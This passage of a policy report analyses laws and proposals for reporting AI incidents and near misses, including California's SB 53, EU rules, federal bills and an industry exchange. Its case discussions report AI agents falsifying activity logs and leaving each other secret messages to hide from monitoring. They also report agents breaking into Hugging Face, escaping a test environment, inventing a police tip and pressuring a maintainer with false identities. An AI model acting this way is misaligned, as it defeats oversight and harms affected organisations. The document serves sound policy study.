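4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Tests designed to bring out this behaviour do not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few specific things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

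The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES need only include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The section does not require a root cause, so a valid report might not help another developer avoid the same failure.

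Members of the public can report incidents too, though Cal OES does not have to review what they send. Journalists and researchers cannot obtain any of the reports through a public records request. As CalMatters (2025) notes, the state can share them with legislators and the governor, but those copies may lack details that a company regards as trade secrets. From January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymised and combined information about the incidents it has reviewed.

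A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but this law sets no penalty for them if they fail to. The European maximum is much higher. A developer with $10 billion in annual turnover could be fined 3 per cent of it, or $300 million.

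Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law doesn't require the summary to list the events behind the assessment, though a careful developer might mention a near miss as evidence of the risk.

### The trigger that needs no injury

The fourth kind of incident is the closest California's law comes to requiring near-miss reports. Suppose an agent doing routine programming for its developer falsifies a record of its activity to hide that it has exceeded its permissions. An engineer notices the same afternoon and stops it. The agent has harmed nobody, but the developer may still have to report the event within 15 days.

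If the agent had exceeded its permissions openly, the developer would have no such duty unless somebody died or was injured. The distinction makes some sense, because a developer that cannot trust its monitoring may miss the next event. But the open violation might have come much closer to causing damage.

The condition about catastrophic risk narrows the duty further. A falsified record might show that a model could hide a major cyberattack, or only that it had found an easy way to finish a task. The developer judges this first, with evidence that nobody else has. If it decides that the event did not demonstrate a materially higher risk, it does not have to tell Cal OES that it considered the question.

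### From the expert report to the final law

The reporting provisions go back to September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter safety bill by state senator Scott Wiener, and asked three academics for advice on how to govern frontier AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which resulted from that request, took no position on any particular bill but recommended a government-run system of "adverse event reporting". In medicine, that means reporting unexpected harm from drugs, vaccines and devices.

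The report notes that similar monitoring in other fields reveals near misses, and it cites ASRS as an example of confidential reporting. It suggests making reporting compulsory for AI developers and voluntary for users. It recommends starting with narrow criteria based on "a tightly defined set of harms", because some systems in other fields had criteria so broad that important reports were lost among trivial ones. The agency in charge should then review the reports regularly and widen the criteria where necessary. California's data breach law developed this way, with several amendments as new threats appeared.

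Bommasani and colleagues do not expect mandatory reporting alone to be enough. They cite evidence that people often fail to report reactions to vaccines even when the rules require it, and they suggest combining reporting requirements with safe harbours or other incentives. They also acknowledge that reading and investigating the reports costs money. By one estimate, the federal cybersecurity agency's mandatory scheme costs billions of dollars over ten years, though they think the benefits probably far exceed the cost.

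SB 53 follows much of this advice. Developers must report, the public may, the criteria are narrow and the reports are confidential. But it contains no safe harbour for a developer that comes forward, and it makes little provision for widening the criteria later. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not to the definition of a critical safety incident. Bommasani and colleagues also saw value in letting agencies share anonymised findings with other developers, but the law requires Cal OES to send its annual report only to the Legislature and the governor.

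An earlier draft of the bill had a wider list of incidents. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July hearing, says the bill "seeks to implement" the expert report. It also gives the definitions at that time, which the table compares with those in the final law.

| Event | Draft of July 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to model weights, or changing or copying them | Always | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
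| Harm from a catastrophic risk | A risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | A risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a model | If it causes death, injury, or damage to money or property rights | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Model deceives its developer | Outside tests designed to bring out this behaviour | The same, but it must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

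The change to the first row is the hardest to defend. The July draft would have required a report within 15 days if someone stole a frontier model's weights. Under the final law, this trigger applies only once the theft has caused a death or injury. That might never happen, or it might happen months later, when the best time to warn other developers has passed.

The experts' preference for narrow criteria does not fully explain these changes. In a second analysis, prepared for a September hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says that legislators narrowed the bill to address opposition concerns. The amendments it lists include limiting some kinds of incident to those that actually result in harm and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In the table, only the number of casualties in the second row became stricter.

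### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended act's list of reportable incidents largely follows California's, but developers will have only 72 hours to report. The reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which otherwise regulates banks and insurers. Illinois lawmakers have also written a reporting duty into SB 315.

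| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems (Article 73) | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authority, or the AI Office in some cases | No |
| EU, general-purpose models (Article 55 and the Code) | Serious incident, including serious cybersecurity breaches under the Code | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Only as background to a serious incident |
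| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent danger to life | Cal OES, or police or another authority in an emergency | Only some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident, largely as in California | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California |

To reduce the overlap, Cal OES can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as California's, and developers can then choose to follow that instead. Guidance documents qualify, so a voluntary federal standard could become binding on developers that chose this route, because failing to meet it would violate Californian law. If the federal standard also covered near misses, those developers would have to report them under Californian law, without any amendment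 to SB 53.

In most of these laws, the deadline runs from the day the company learns of the event, so it doesn't push companies to discover events sooner. Anthropic called the Philadelphia police nine days after finding the false tip. If the tip had been reportable, and the police the right recipient, the call would have met California's 15-day deadline but missed New York's 72-hour deadline.

### Applying the rules to the Hugging Face breach

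At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, Cal OES's deputy director for homeland security, said that the July breach of Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson later said that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Snow was clearly right about three of the four triggers. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. If the July draft had become law, OpenAI might have had to report the breach as a loss of control that damaged property rights, since the agents copied private code and Hugging Face had to respond to the intrusion.

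The deception trigger is harder to rule out. Mission Local reports that, according to the research nonprofit METR, the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. The law excludes evaluations only from this trigger, and only if they are designed to bring out deception, though Mission Local describes SB 53 more generally as covering incidents outside an evaluation. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skill, so the exclusion arguably does not apply.

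The remaining question is whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law lists both autonomous cyberattacks and evading a developer's control as dangerous conduct, and about 700 agents joined the attack. But the agents were trying to get the answers to a test, and trying to cheat is weak evidence of a risk to more than 50 lives. Snow gave his opinion about two weeks before METR's report came out, so he may not have known about the faked logs. The fuller evidence makes his conclusion less secure, though a court might still agree with him.

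California has other powers, and its attorney general has announced an investigation into the breach. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered it. But a reporting law is supposed to make companies tell officials about such events promptly, and here Hugging Face and OpenAI told the public instead.

Under EU law, OpenAI arguably did not have to report the breach either. Küsters points to two provisions in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a paper for the Centre for European Policy, a think tank. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Article 55 applies to providers of models already on it. OpenAI was running an internal test with an unreleased model. Küsters considers the gap structural, because developers run their most demanding tests before release. He contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators cover test flights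 as well as ordinary ones.

The argument is weaker if a released model also took part. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) names GPT-5.6 Sol among the models involved, though the entry is a machine-written summary and does not represent the OECD's official view. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, an unsigned news article, also names GPT-5.6 Sol alongside "a more capable unreleased model", which implies that Sol was already available. OpenAI has said that an unreleased research model was chiefly responsible, which leaves open the possibility that another model contributed. Article 55 might then apply to that other model. The exemption in Article 2(8) also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to planned trials and poorly fits a test from which a model escaped.

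OpenAI notified the EU authorities anyway. The same news article quotes a Commission official saying on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of their incidents before the incidents became public. If the official was right, OpenAI told the Commission within about a day of tracing the breach to its agents, well inside the Code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches. But OpenAI may have given informal notice rather than a report under Article 55, and the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August.

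So OpenAI promptly notified the Commission of an event it may have had no duty to report, while California, where the company is based, did not require a report. OpenAI may have done so partly because the Commission was about to gain the power to fine it. The company was also a full signatory of the Code, and it knew that Hugging Face had already published a notice about the attack. Its report is therefore not evidence that it would have reported a breach nobody else had noticed.

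Even a formal report might not have helped other developers much. GovAI points out that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation of an incident or routine sharing of the lessons with the rest of the industry. OpenAI did let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, but it limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded, which could have been the most useful parts for another developer.

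### How many reports regulators have received

The public knows very little about how often companies use these systems. Cal OES takes reports through an online portal, but the page that links to it, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, doesn't give the number of reports received. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that examined the bill, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds when it passed.

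The annual report from 2027 should provide a first count, but a low number will be hard to interpret. If Cal OES has received no reports, perhaps no event met the definition, or developers missed the events that did, or they found them and decided that the risk had not materially increased. If the number is higher, Cal OES would find it hard to conceal which of the few developers had reported, and the law forbids it to include anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. The report may therefore contain little beyond totals.

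## The case for making near-miss reports compulsory

The number of reports California receives will depend partly on which events developers decide are reportable. If reporting near misses were voluntary, developers would have even more choice, and supporters of a legal duty to report expect they would withhold the most important events.

The argument starts with the harm a report can do to the developer that sends it. A developer risks little by reporting that an agent opened the wrong test file, but reporting that an agent nearly shut down a hospital's network could bring lawsuits, questions from Congress and a delayed product launch. Suppose developers have 100 minor near misses and 10 grave ones in a year, and report half of the minor ones but only a tenth of the grave ones. The channel then receives 50 minor reports and one grave one, so grave events make up 9 per cent of near misses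 but only 2 per cent of reports.

Voluntary reporting also exposes companies that offer information to more scrutiny than less cooperative ones, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. The reaction to Anthropic's October disclosure fits that description. If every developer had to report, a report would no longer single out the company that sent it. An engineer who wanted to report a near miss would also no longer have to persuade the company's lawyers that reporting was worth the risk.

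Evidence from other fields gives the argument some support. Dixon and Frase (2024) looked at reporting in healthcare, transport and cybersecurity in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. This finding doesn't show that the missing incidents were the worst ones, and compulsory systems also miss events, including some reactions to vaccines.

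A compulsory report can still be confidential. Wei and Heim treat the enforcement of reporting and the anonymity of reporters as separate design choices. Supporters of compulsory reporting and supporters of an aviation-style channel therefore disagree mainly about whether a developer may decline to report.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

Zaheed Kara's brief for policymakers, which GovAI published on 18 September 2026, covers the rules in the EU and the American states. The table pairs each of the brief's recommendations with a gap it would close.

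| Recommendation | Gap |
|---|---|
| Extend mandatory reporting to near misses | Most duties begin only after serious harm |
| Include events during training, evaluation and internal use | EU law exempts much testing before release, and the Hugging Face breach began in a test |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI could limit what outside investigators examined |
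| Require more reliable attribution of agents | Hugging Face did not know whose agent had broken in |
| Specify what data frontier developers must preserve | EU rules on logs leave out details of what agents did |
| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | California's law offers a developer no protection for coming forward |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | Neither the EU nor California routinely passes lessons to other developers |

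A reporting requirement needs to cover both near misses and internal testing. If the EU added near misses to its definition but kept the exemption for testing, developers could still stay silent about much of what goes wrong before release. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assess separately whether the law requires reports and whether reporting explicitly covers near misses. The EU largely meets the first test but not the second.

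The duty to report would also be easier to enforce if investigators could reliably trace an agent to the company running it, which Transluce could not always do. A regulator could then check whether that company had reported the event.

Extending the rules to evaluation is complicated because developers do not run every test themselves. Trajectory Labs was running the agents that targeted Epoch AI's website, so the developer of the underlying model may have known nothing about it. A law would need to put the reporting duty on whoever ran the test, or require that organisation to tell the developer.

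### The hybrid design

Dixon and Frase would combine three kinds of report. Organisations would have to report certain incidents, usually to a government agency. Individuals and groups could voluntarily report events that the mandatory rules don't cover. Members of the public, journalists and watchdogs could also report what they had seen. With a hospital's triage system, for example, the company responsible might have to report a patient's death, a nurse could voluntarily report a mistake she caught, and a patient's family could report a problem that neither had noticed.

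Dixon and Frase wanted a central authority to set minimum requirements, which agencies in different fields could adapt. A standard classification would make the reports comparable, and an independent agency would investigate the causes of significant incidents. They also suggested collecting some technical information automatically, so that reports would depend less on what a company chose to write.

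In 2024, researchers found only two databases actively collecting AI incidents of every kind, and both relied on the public to submit media reports. One of them, the AI Incident Database, held 2,813 reports about 547 incidents in September 2023, or about five reports per incident.

The 2024 brief described an AI incident as an event in which somebody experienced harm, and it left open which incidents organisations would have to report. Dixon and Frase's 2025 follow-up widened the term to include near misses, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026).

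Even people who favour a mix of compulsory and voluntary reporting disagree about where near misses belong. A supporter of a federal database quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* would make reports compulsory for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological or nuclear materials, but voluntary for near misses. This would be easier to pass and to run, but developers could choose not to report a grave event that was avoided by luck.

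### The European aviation rules

The EU's Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, requires people in aviation to report close calls, and Britain kept a version of it after leaving the EU. The regulation covers "occurrences", which include events that could endanger an aircraft or a person if nobody corrects the problem. A separate list specifies which occurrences people must report, including near collisions with other aircraft or with the ground. The United crew would have had to report their 1974 approach if they had made it in Europe today.

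The duty falls on individuals as well as companies. A pilot, controller or mechanic must report an occurrence within 72 hours of learning of it, usually through an employer. The employer then has up to 72 hours to notify the national authority. People can report other hazards voluntarily. *Safety reporting and Just Culture*, from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, describes both kinds of report as part of the same effort to prevent accidents.

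The regulation relies on "just culture", the aviation principle that people should not be punished for honest mistakes consistent with their training and experience, but remain answerable for gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts. Authorities must generally not start proceedings over an unintentional breach they know about only because someone reported it, though national criminal law still applies. Names and other personal details must stay out of the national database, and companies must remove identifying details from what they circulate to staff.

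Five years after the regulation entered into force, the European Commission reviewed it and found that reports had become more numerous, more complete and of better quality. The Commission also credited the regulation with making it possible to protect reporters, but found difficulties in putting just culture into practice. The Commission was reviewing its own policy, and a rise in reports does not prove that flying became safer. Rowan Powel, head of safety data management at the EU's aviation safety agency, calls occurrence reporting "enormously effective" in his slide presentation *AI and Data 4 Safety*, and says it is part of the reason that deaths have fallen since the 1970s.

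In 1975, American pilots would not send reports to their regulator. Under these rules, Britain's regulator receives them in large numbers, which suggests that a duty to report, combined with protection, can overcome some of that mistrust. But aviation has an advantage over most proposals for AI, because a controller and a pilot may both have to report the same near collision, while those proposals put the duty on the developer alone.

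Michael Chatzipanagiotis argues for applying aviation's lessons to the EU's AI Act in *Incident reporting and investigation under the AI Act* (2026). According to Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), Chatzipanagiotis favours separating reporting from liability and using independent investigators. The Act currently has providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities that also enforce the rules, so a provider that explains its own mistake may be giving them evidence to fine it. Separating reporting from enforcement would make it safer for providers to be candid, but the EU would also have to change the definition of a serious incident for the duty to cover near misses.

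### The federal proposals

Four proposals put before Congress in 2026 would create some form of federal reporting.

| Proposal | Status | Who would report | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Frontier developers | No separate category; the FRONTIER Act carries its core forward |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House on 23 July | Frontier developers | Some, through triggers that require no harm |
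| AI Incident Reporting Act | House bill, text of 23 June | Developers that the Commerce Department designates | Yes, if luck alone prevented a serious event |
| Defense Department programme | Subcommittee proposal for the 2027 defence bill, as of 2 June | Defense Department staff and contractors | Yes, if harm was foreseeable |

The draft Great American AI Act would have given developers 15 days to report. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, with four co-sponsors from both parties, based the FRONTIER Act on the core of that draft and cut the deadline to 72 hours. They introduced the bill two days after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face breach.

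Three of the FRONTIER Act's four reporting triggers require no harm. A developer would have to report unauthorised access to a model's weights, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, or a loss of control. The bill does not define "loss of control" precisely. The Hugging Face breach would probably qualify, but it is less clear whether the bill would cover a model that filled in the wrong form during an ordinary test.

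A report under the FRONTIER Act would have to contain little more than the date, why the event qualified and whether it involved internal use. The bill leaves any further details to later regulations and gives officials no power to demand documents. It would also override the reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois. Developers would have to report more kinds of event than those states require, but officials could still struggle to find out what had happened.

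Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a House bill, covers near misses more directly. A developer would have seven days to report certain dangerous capabilities and conduct, including a model's attempts to evade oversight or gain unauthorised access to systems. It would also have to report a near miss if the event was reasonably likely, would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety, and was avoided only for reasons unrelated to the developer's safeguards. Under the bill, these reasons include a third party's actions, a user's lack of skill or intent, and "other fortuity".

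If a model gave a user most of what they needed to attack a power station's control system, and the attack failed only because the user couldn't follow the instructions, the developer would have to report it. If the developer's filter had blocked the answer, this clause would not apply, although the developer might still have to report the model's dangerous capability. This distinction spares developers from filing a report every time a safeguard works, but it could also hide how often safeguards nearly fail.

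The clause would probably not cover the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Someone else's spam filter stopped the message, as the bill envisages, but a single invented sighting is unlikely to count as a serious risk to national security or public safety. Even a law written to cover near misses can therefore exclude one that would be useful to other developers.

Moran's bill would give the government stronger investigative powers than the FRONTIER Act. The Commerce Department could inspect records, issue subpoenas and impose penalties of up to $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately. Courts and regulators generally could not use a report against the developer that sent it, though they could act on evidence obtained independently. The department would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of each report within 30 days, or within 48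 hours if the report described an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm. Informing that many people could make developers nervous about leaks.

The proposed Defense Department programme has the broadest wording. According to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, it would cover events in which an AI system "could foreseeably cause unintended harm", operates outside approved limits or performs materially worse. The draft includes protected disclosures for service members, civilian staff and contractors. A person who reports in good faith would not face adverse contract action "on the basis of that report alone", though action on other grounds would still be possible. Wiley notes that it is unclear who would have to report, and warns that contractors may become more hesitant to share unfinished models with the government.

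### Defining a near miss in law

Company lawyers can reasonably object that they need to know exactly what to report. Sidhu and colleagues list two problems as open, how to distinguish an incident from a near miss and how to count a recurring failure. If an agent tries the same forbidden action 500 times overnight and fails each time, it is unclear whether the developer should report one near miss or 500.

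In aviation, the answer is largely a list, which officials can revise. Papageorgiou (2026), in *EU occurrence reporting rules now include information security*, describes an amendment that added abnormal system behaviour caused by an information security incident to the list. Its examples include malware infections and compromised data. An AI regulator could likewise start with a few observable events, such as an agent reaching the internet from a supposedly closed test environment. It could also specify that repeated attempts from one cause belong in one report.

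Arnold and Llerena would give regulators limited powers to refine the rules as they learn which events matter. They object to laws that require a report only when several contested facts are all true, such as that a model deceived its developer and that this increased catastrophic risk. Officials often need the report to determine whether those facts are true.

A list would still miss new kinds of failure. Few people drafting one in 2025 would have thought to include an AI model inventing a witness in a murder case. Voluntary reporting alongside the list could catch some of these failures, as it does in European aviation, and regulators could then add the serious ones to the list.

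### Trivial and defensive reports

A broad duty could also make useful reports harder to find. The CAA receives tens of thousands of mandatory reports a month, which its staff must sort and label, and it is testing whether AI can help. Powel calls occurrence reporting "resource hungry" and says consistency is hard to achieve at scale.

AI developers could produce large numbers of reports too. If one in 100,000 of the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's wider search had contained a reportable near miss, that search alone would have led to about 4,800 reports. A small state office could not investigate them all, and a developer might send everything rather than risk a penalty for leaving something out.

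Reports do not all need the same urgency or detail. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice when an event needs quick attention, followed by a fuller report once the company has dealt with it. For many other events they favour periodic reports, which could combine similar cases. A developer might cover 300 blocked attempts with the same cause in one quarterly entry, and send a separate report on the one attempt that succeeded.

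Defensive writing is harder to prevent. A law can require a developer to disclose that an agent left its test environment, but the developer's lawyers may remove anything that helps explain why. Regulators can demand a root cause and ask follow-up questions, but people are more likely to give useful answers if they do not expect to be punished for them. GovAI's proposal to combine compulsory reports with safe harbours therefore seems better than relying on penalties alone.

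A reporting duty could even discourage developers from looking for near misses. Arnold and Llerena warn that if reporting depends on a risk assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for it, a company has a reason to do the assessment badly or skip it. The same applies to searches of old transcripts, so a near-miss law would also need to require a minimum level of monitoring.

### Enforcing the duty

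Flores's objection that outsiders cannot see what a developer leaves out also applies to compulsory reporting. Under Moran's bill, a developer that hid an event for 30 days could face a penalty of up to $60 million, but the expected penalty is zero if there is no chance of discovery. If reporting would cost the developer $5 million in legal fees and delays, hiding the event would be cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery were above about 8 per cent, even assuming the maximum penalty.

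Audits could raise that chance. Suppose an auditor examines a random 5 per cent of a developer's test runs and recognises every near miss among them. The auditor has a 5 per cent chance of finding a single hidden event, but about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one of ten events hidden in different runs. Such audits would work better against habitual concealment than against a single hidden event, unless auditors also concentrated on the riskiest tests.

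Auditors need records to examine. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend keeping message histories, execution logs and details of connected systems. They note that the EU's Code of Practice accepts that companies cannot reconstruct everything afterwards. Clocks on different machines may be out of sync, so even the order of an agent's actions can be uncertain. Logs were faked in the July breach, so developers would also need to keep at least one copy of the records where the agents could not alter it.

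Records and automated monitors will not reveal everything. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3 per cent of production incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. Those were faults in commercial services, so the proportion may be quite different for agents that break limits during tests. Still, the finding supports letting staff, customers and outsiders report directly, as Dixon and Frase propose. If a customer reports an incident and the developer does not, the regulator has a reason to ask for the logs.

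Keeping more logs increases the risk to privacy, because records of how people use an AI system can contain personal information, and Sidhu and colleagues note that removing names may not fully protect those people. Internal tests usually involve far less customer data, and they are also where outsiders are least likely to discover a near miss on their own. Lawmakers could therefore start with strict log preservation rules and audits for those tests.

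## The case for an exchange run by industry

Companies could agree to keep such records and report near misses from them without waiting for lawmakers. Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed this on 4 August 2026 under the name Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, had launched the alliance on 27 July, six days after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face breach. The alliance grew from about two dozen members to more than 120 in a week, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Its members include technology companies such as Intel and Cloudflare, as well as the financial companies BlackRock, Capital One and Visa.

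The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, published the draft and asked for comments. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face led the drafting, and one of these companies had been the victim of the breach a few weeks earlier. The foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) explains that companies usually investigate AI security incidents internally, so what they learn stays inside the company. SAFE would collect reports in confidence, warn the organisations affected, look for safeguards that keep failing and publish guidance on fixing them. The foundation cites ASRS as a model but mistakenly describes it as a system for responding to accidents.

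### What members would report

Joining would be voluntary, but members would then agree to report certain events. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* lists three kinds of incident, in which an AI system:

- enters or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation
- breaches confidential information
- keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that it has no permission to do so

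The last of these requires neither damage nor a successful break-in, so it would cover some near misses. The incident in which agents went back to Epoch AI's live website after Trajectory Labs had redirected them would probably qualify. Members would also have to report certain other near misses.

The false tip to the Philadelphia police and the visa applications fit SAFE less well, because the three listed kinds of incident are all about security and the models filled in public forms without breaking into anything. A member might still be able to report such cases, since SiliconANGLE describes SAFE as a channel for "agent misbehavior" too.

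Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". A member must report an event even if an operator or a model believed that the system was simulated, though the member can say so in its explanation. In Anthropic's summer cases, for example, the prompts had told the models that they had no internet connection. The rule also makes the decision to report fairly simple, because a member would need to establish that its agent entered somebody else's system, which is easier to settle than California's test for deception.

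Members would have to preserve nine categories of evidence, according to TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* (2026). These include the prompts, a record of the agent's steps, the tools it used, its identity and permissions, and any points at which a person approved an action. The approvals are a valuable addition to a log of the agent's actions. TinyFish objects that such a list also determines which events anyone will notice, since an event that left none of these records may never reach the exchange. This is a fair concern about small companies with poor logs, though they could at least use the list to decide what to start recording.

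### One report from start to finish

Suppose a travel company in the alliance uses an AI agent to compare hotel prices. On Monday 2 November an engineer discovers that the agent has got into a hotel chain's booking system and opened reservations, some of them made by the travel company's own customers. The table shows what the company would do, assuming every deadline runs from the day of discovery.

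| Deadline | Date | Action |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | 2 November | Tell the hotel chain |
| 72 hours after a credible data exposure | 5 November | Warn the customers whose details the agent may have seen |
| Four business days | 6 November | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | 2 December | Publish a preliminary factual report, if appropriate |
| 90 days | 31 January | Give an update on the repairs |

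SAFE would compare the report with others. If agents at three more members had got into booking systems in the same way, SAFE could recommend a shared safeguard. If the hotel's system had kept the agent out, there would be no customers to warn, but the company might still have to report a near miss.

The schedule would have made a difference in the Australian case. OpenAI found in August that the agent had accessed the Medicare statistics portal but did not tell the Australian authorities until 10 September, when it emailed a public mailbox, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. The delay was therefore at least ten days. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has conceded that the company should have been much faster.

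Disclosure is slow elsewhere too. The security company Manifold examined 59 public incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents did harmful things their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. That figure includes the time before anyone noticed, so it is not directly comparable with SAFE's 30 days, which start at discovery. A SAFE member that took 60 days to discover a breach could publish on day 90 and still meet the deadline.

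Manifold also found that only 24 per cent of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12 per cent gave the exact model and version. SAFE's evidence rules would help, but only if members shared what they kept, including logs, with engineers at other companies.

### What industry could do better

The alliance's most frequent argument is speed. Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* says that defenders must move "at agent speed" and that they can best do so together. Four business days is quicker than the 15 days California allows. If OpenAI had belonged to a working exchange, and the near-miss rule had covered its first warning signs in late May 2026, other developers could have heard about them in early June, about a month before the breach of Hugging Face.

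The exchange could also publish its lessons in machine-readable form, such as reusable tests, detection rules and recommended configurations. Irregular's mistake with an invented company name could become an automatic check that every member runs before a test, which would be more reliable than depending on the right engineer to read a newsletter. Publishing these tools while keeping the reports private would also reconcile a confidential exchange with an alliance devoted to openness.

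The second argument is technical competence. An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools and carries out its actions. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that the harness captures everything an agent does and so serves as its flight recorder. Cybersecurity experts who could read those records would choose better safeguards for the whole industry. Some alliance members already do similar work. Uber has a system that reconstructs what led an agent to act, and runs it on more than 200,000 agent sessions a day.

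Boitano's comparison is not quite right, because flight recorders serve accident investigators, while ASRS relies on pilots' own accounts. But the recorder may be the better model for AI, since an agent cannot reliably explain its own mistakes. SAFE would be stronger if it also asked the engineers involved what they were thinking.

Ordinary security reporting does not handle these failures well. When researchers find a flaw in a program, they can give it a number and the maker can issue a patch. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out that an agent's misconduct often has no patch and may not happen the same way twice. He expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because companies do not publish cases in which an agent tests a boundary and fails. Eurasia Review's *The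 Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes an agent in the British AISI's July test that tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, but other maintainers would benefit from knowing about the tactic.

Proponents also expect companies to share near misses because their security teams already warn one another about attackers. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that companies "want to share" and that there had been "very little pushback". Threat sharing shows that rival security teams can set up a channel and use it quickly, but it is weaker evidence that companies would report their own failures. A bank that warns others about a criminal's methods is describing somebody else's wrongdoing, but a company that reports its own agent is describing its own mistake, and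 its lawyers might not allow that.

A better argument is that an industry exchange could cover more organizations. SAFE would apply to both open and proprietary systems, and the alliance wants developers, cloud providers, toolmakers, researchers, operators of critical infrastructure and companies that deploy AI to take part. California's law places its reporting duty only on frontier developers. If a bank runs an open model on its own computers, the model's developer has no logs and may never hear of a near miss, so only the bank can report it. A large membership would also make de-identification easier. For example, three details that would narrow a group of eight frontier developers to one would still leave 15 possible sources in a group of 120 members.

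### No safe harbour

SAFE offers companies no legal protection for what they disclose. According to TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, the draft states that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". In a lawsuit, the hotel chain's lawyers could demand the records a member keeps for the exchange. TinyFish contrasts this with the protections ASRS gives pilots, and expects companies to stay silent if silence is safer.

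The alliance is relying on the security industry's culture to overcome this. As a private body, it cannot grant immunity, which only lawmakers and regulators can do, and a company may have to keep many of the same logs for other reasons. The alliance's defenders could raise both points, but neither gives a cautious lawyer a reason to approve a report.

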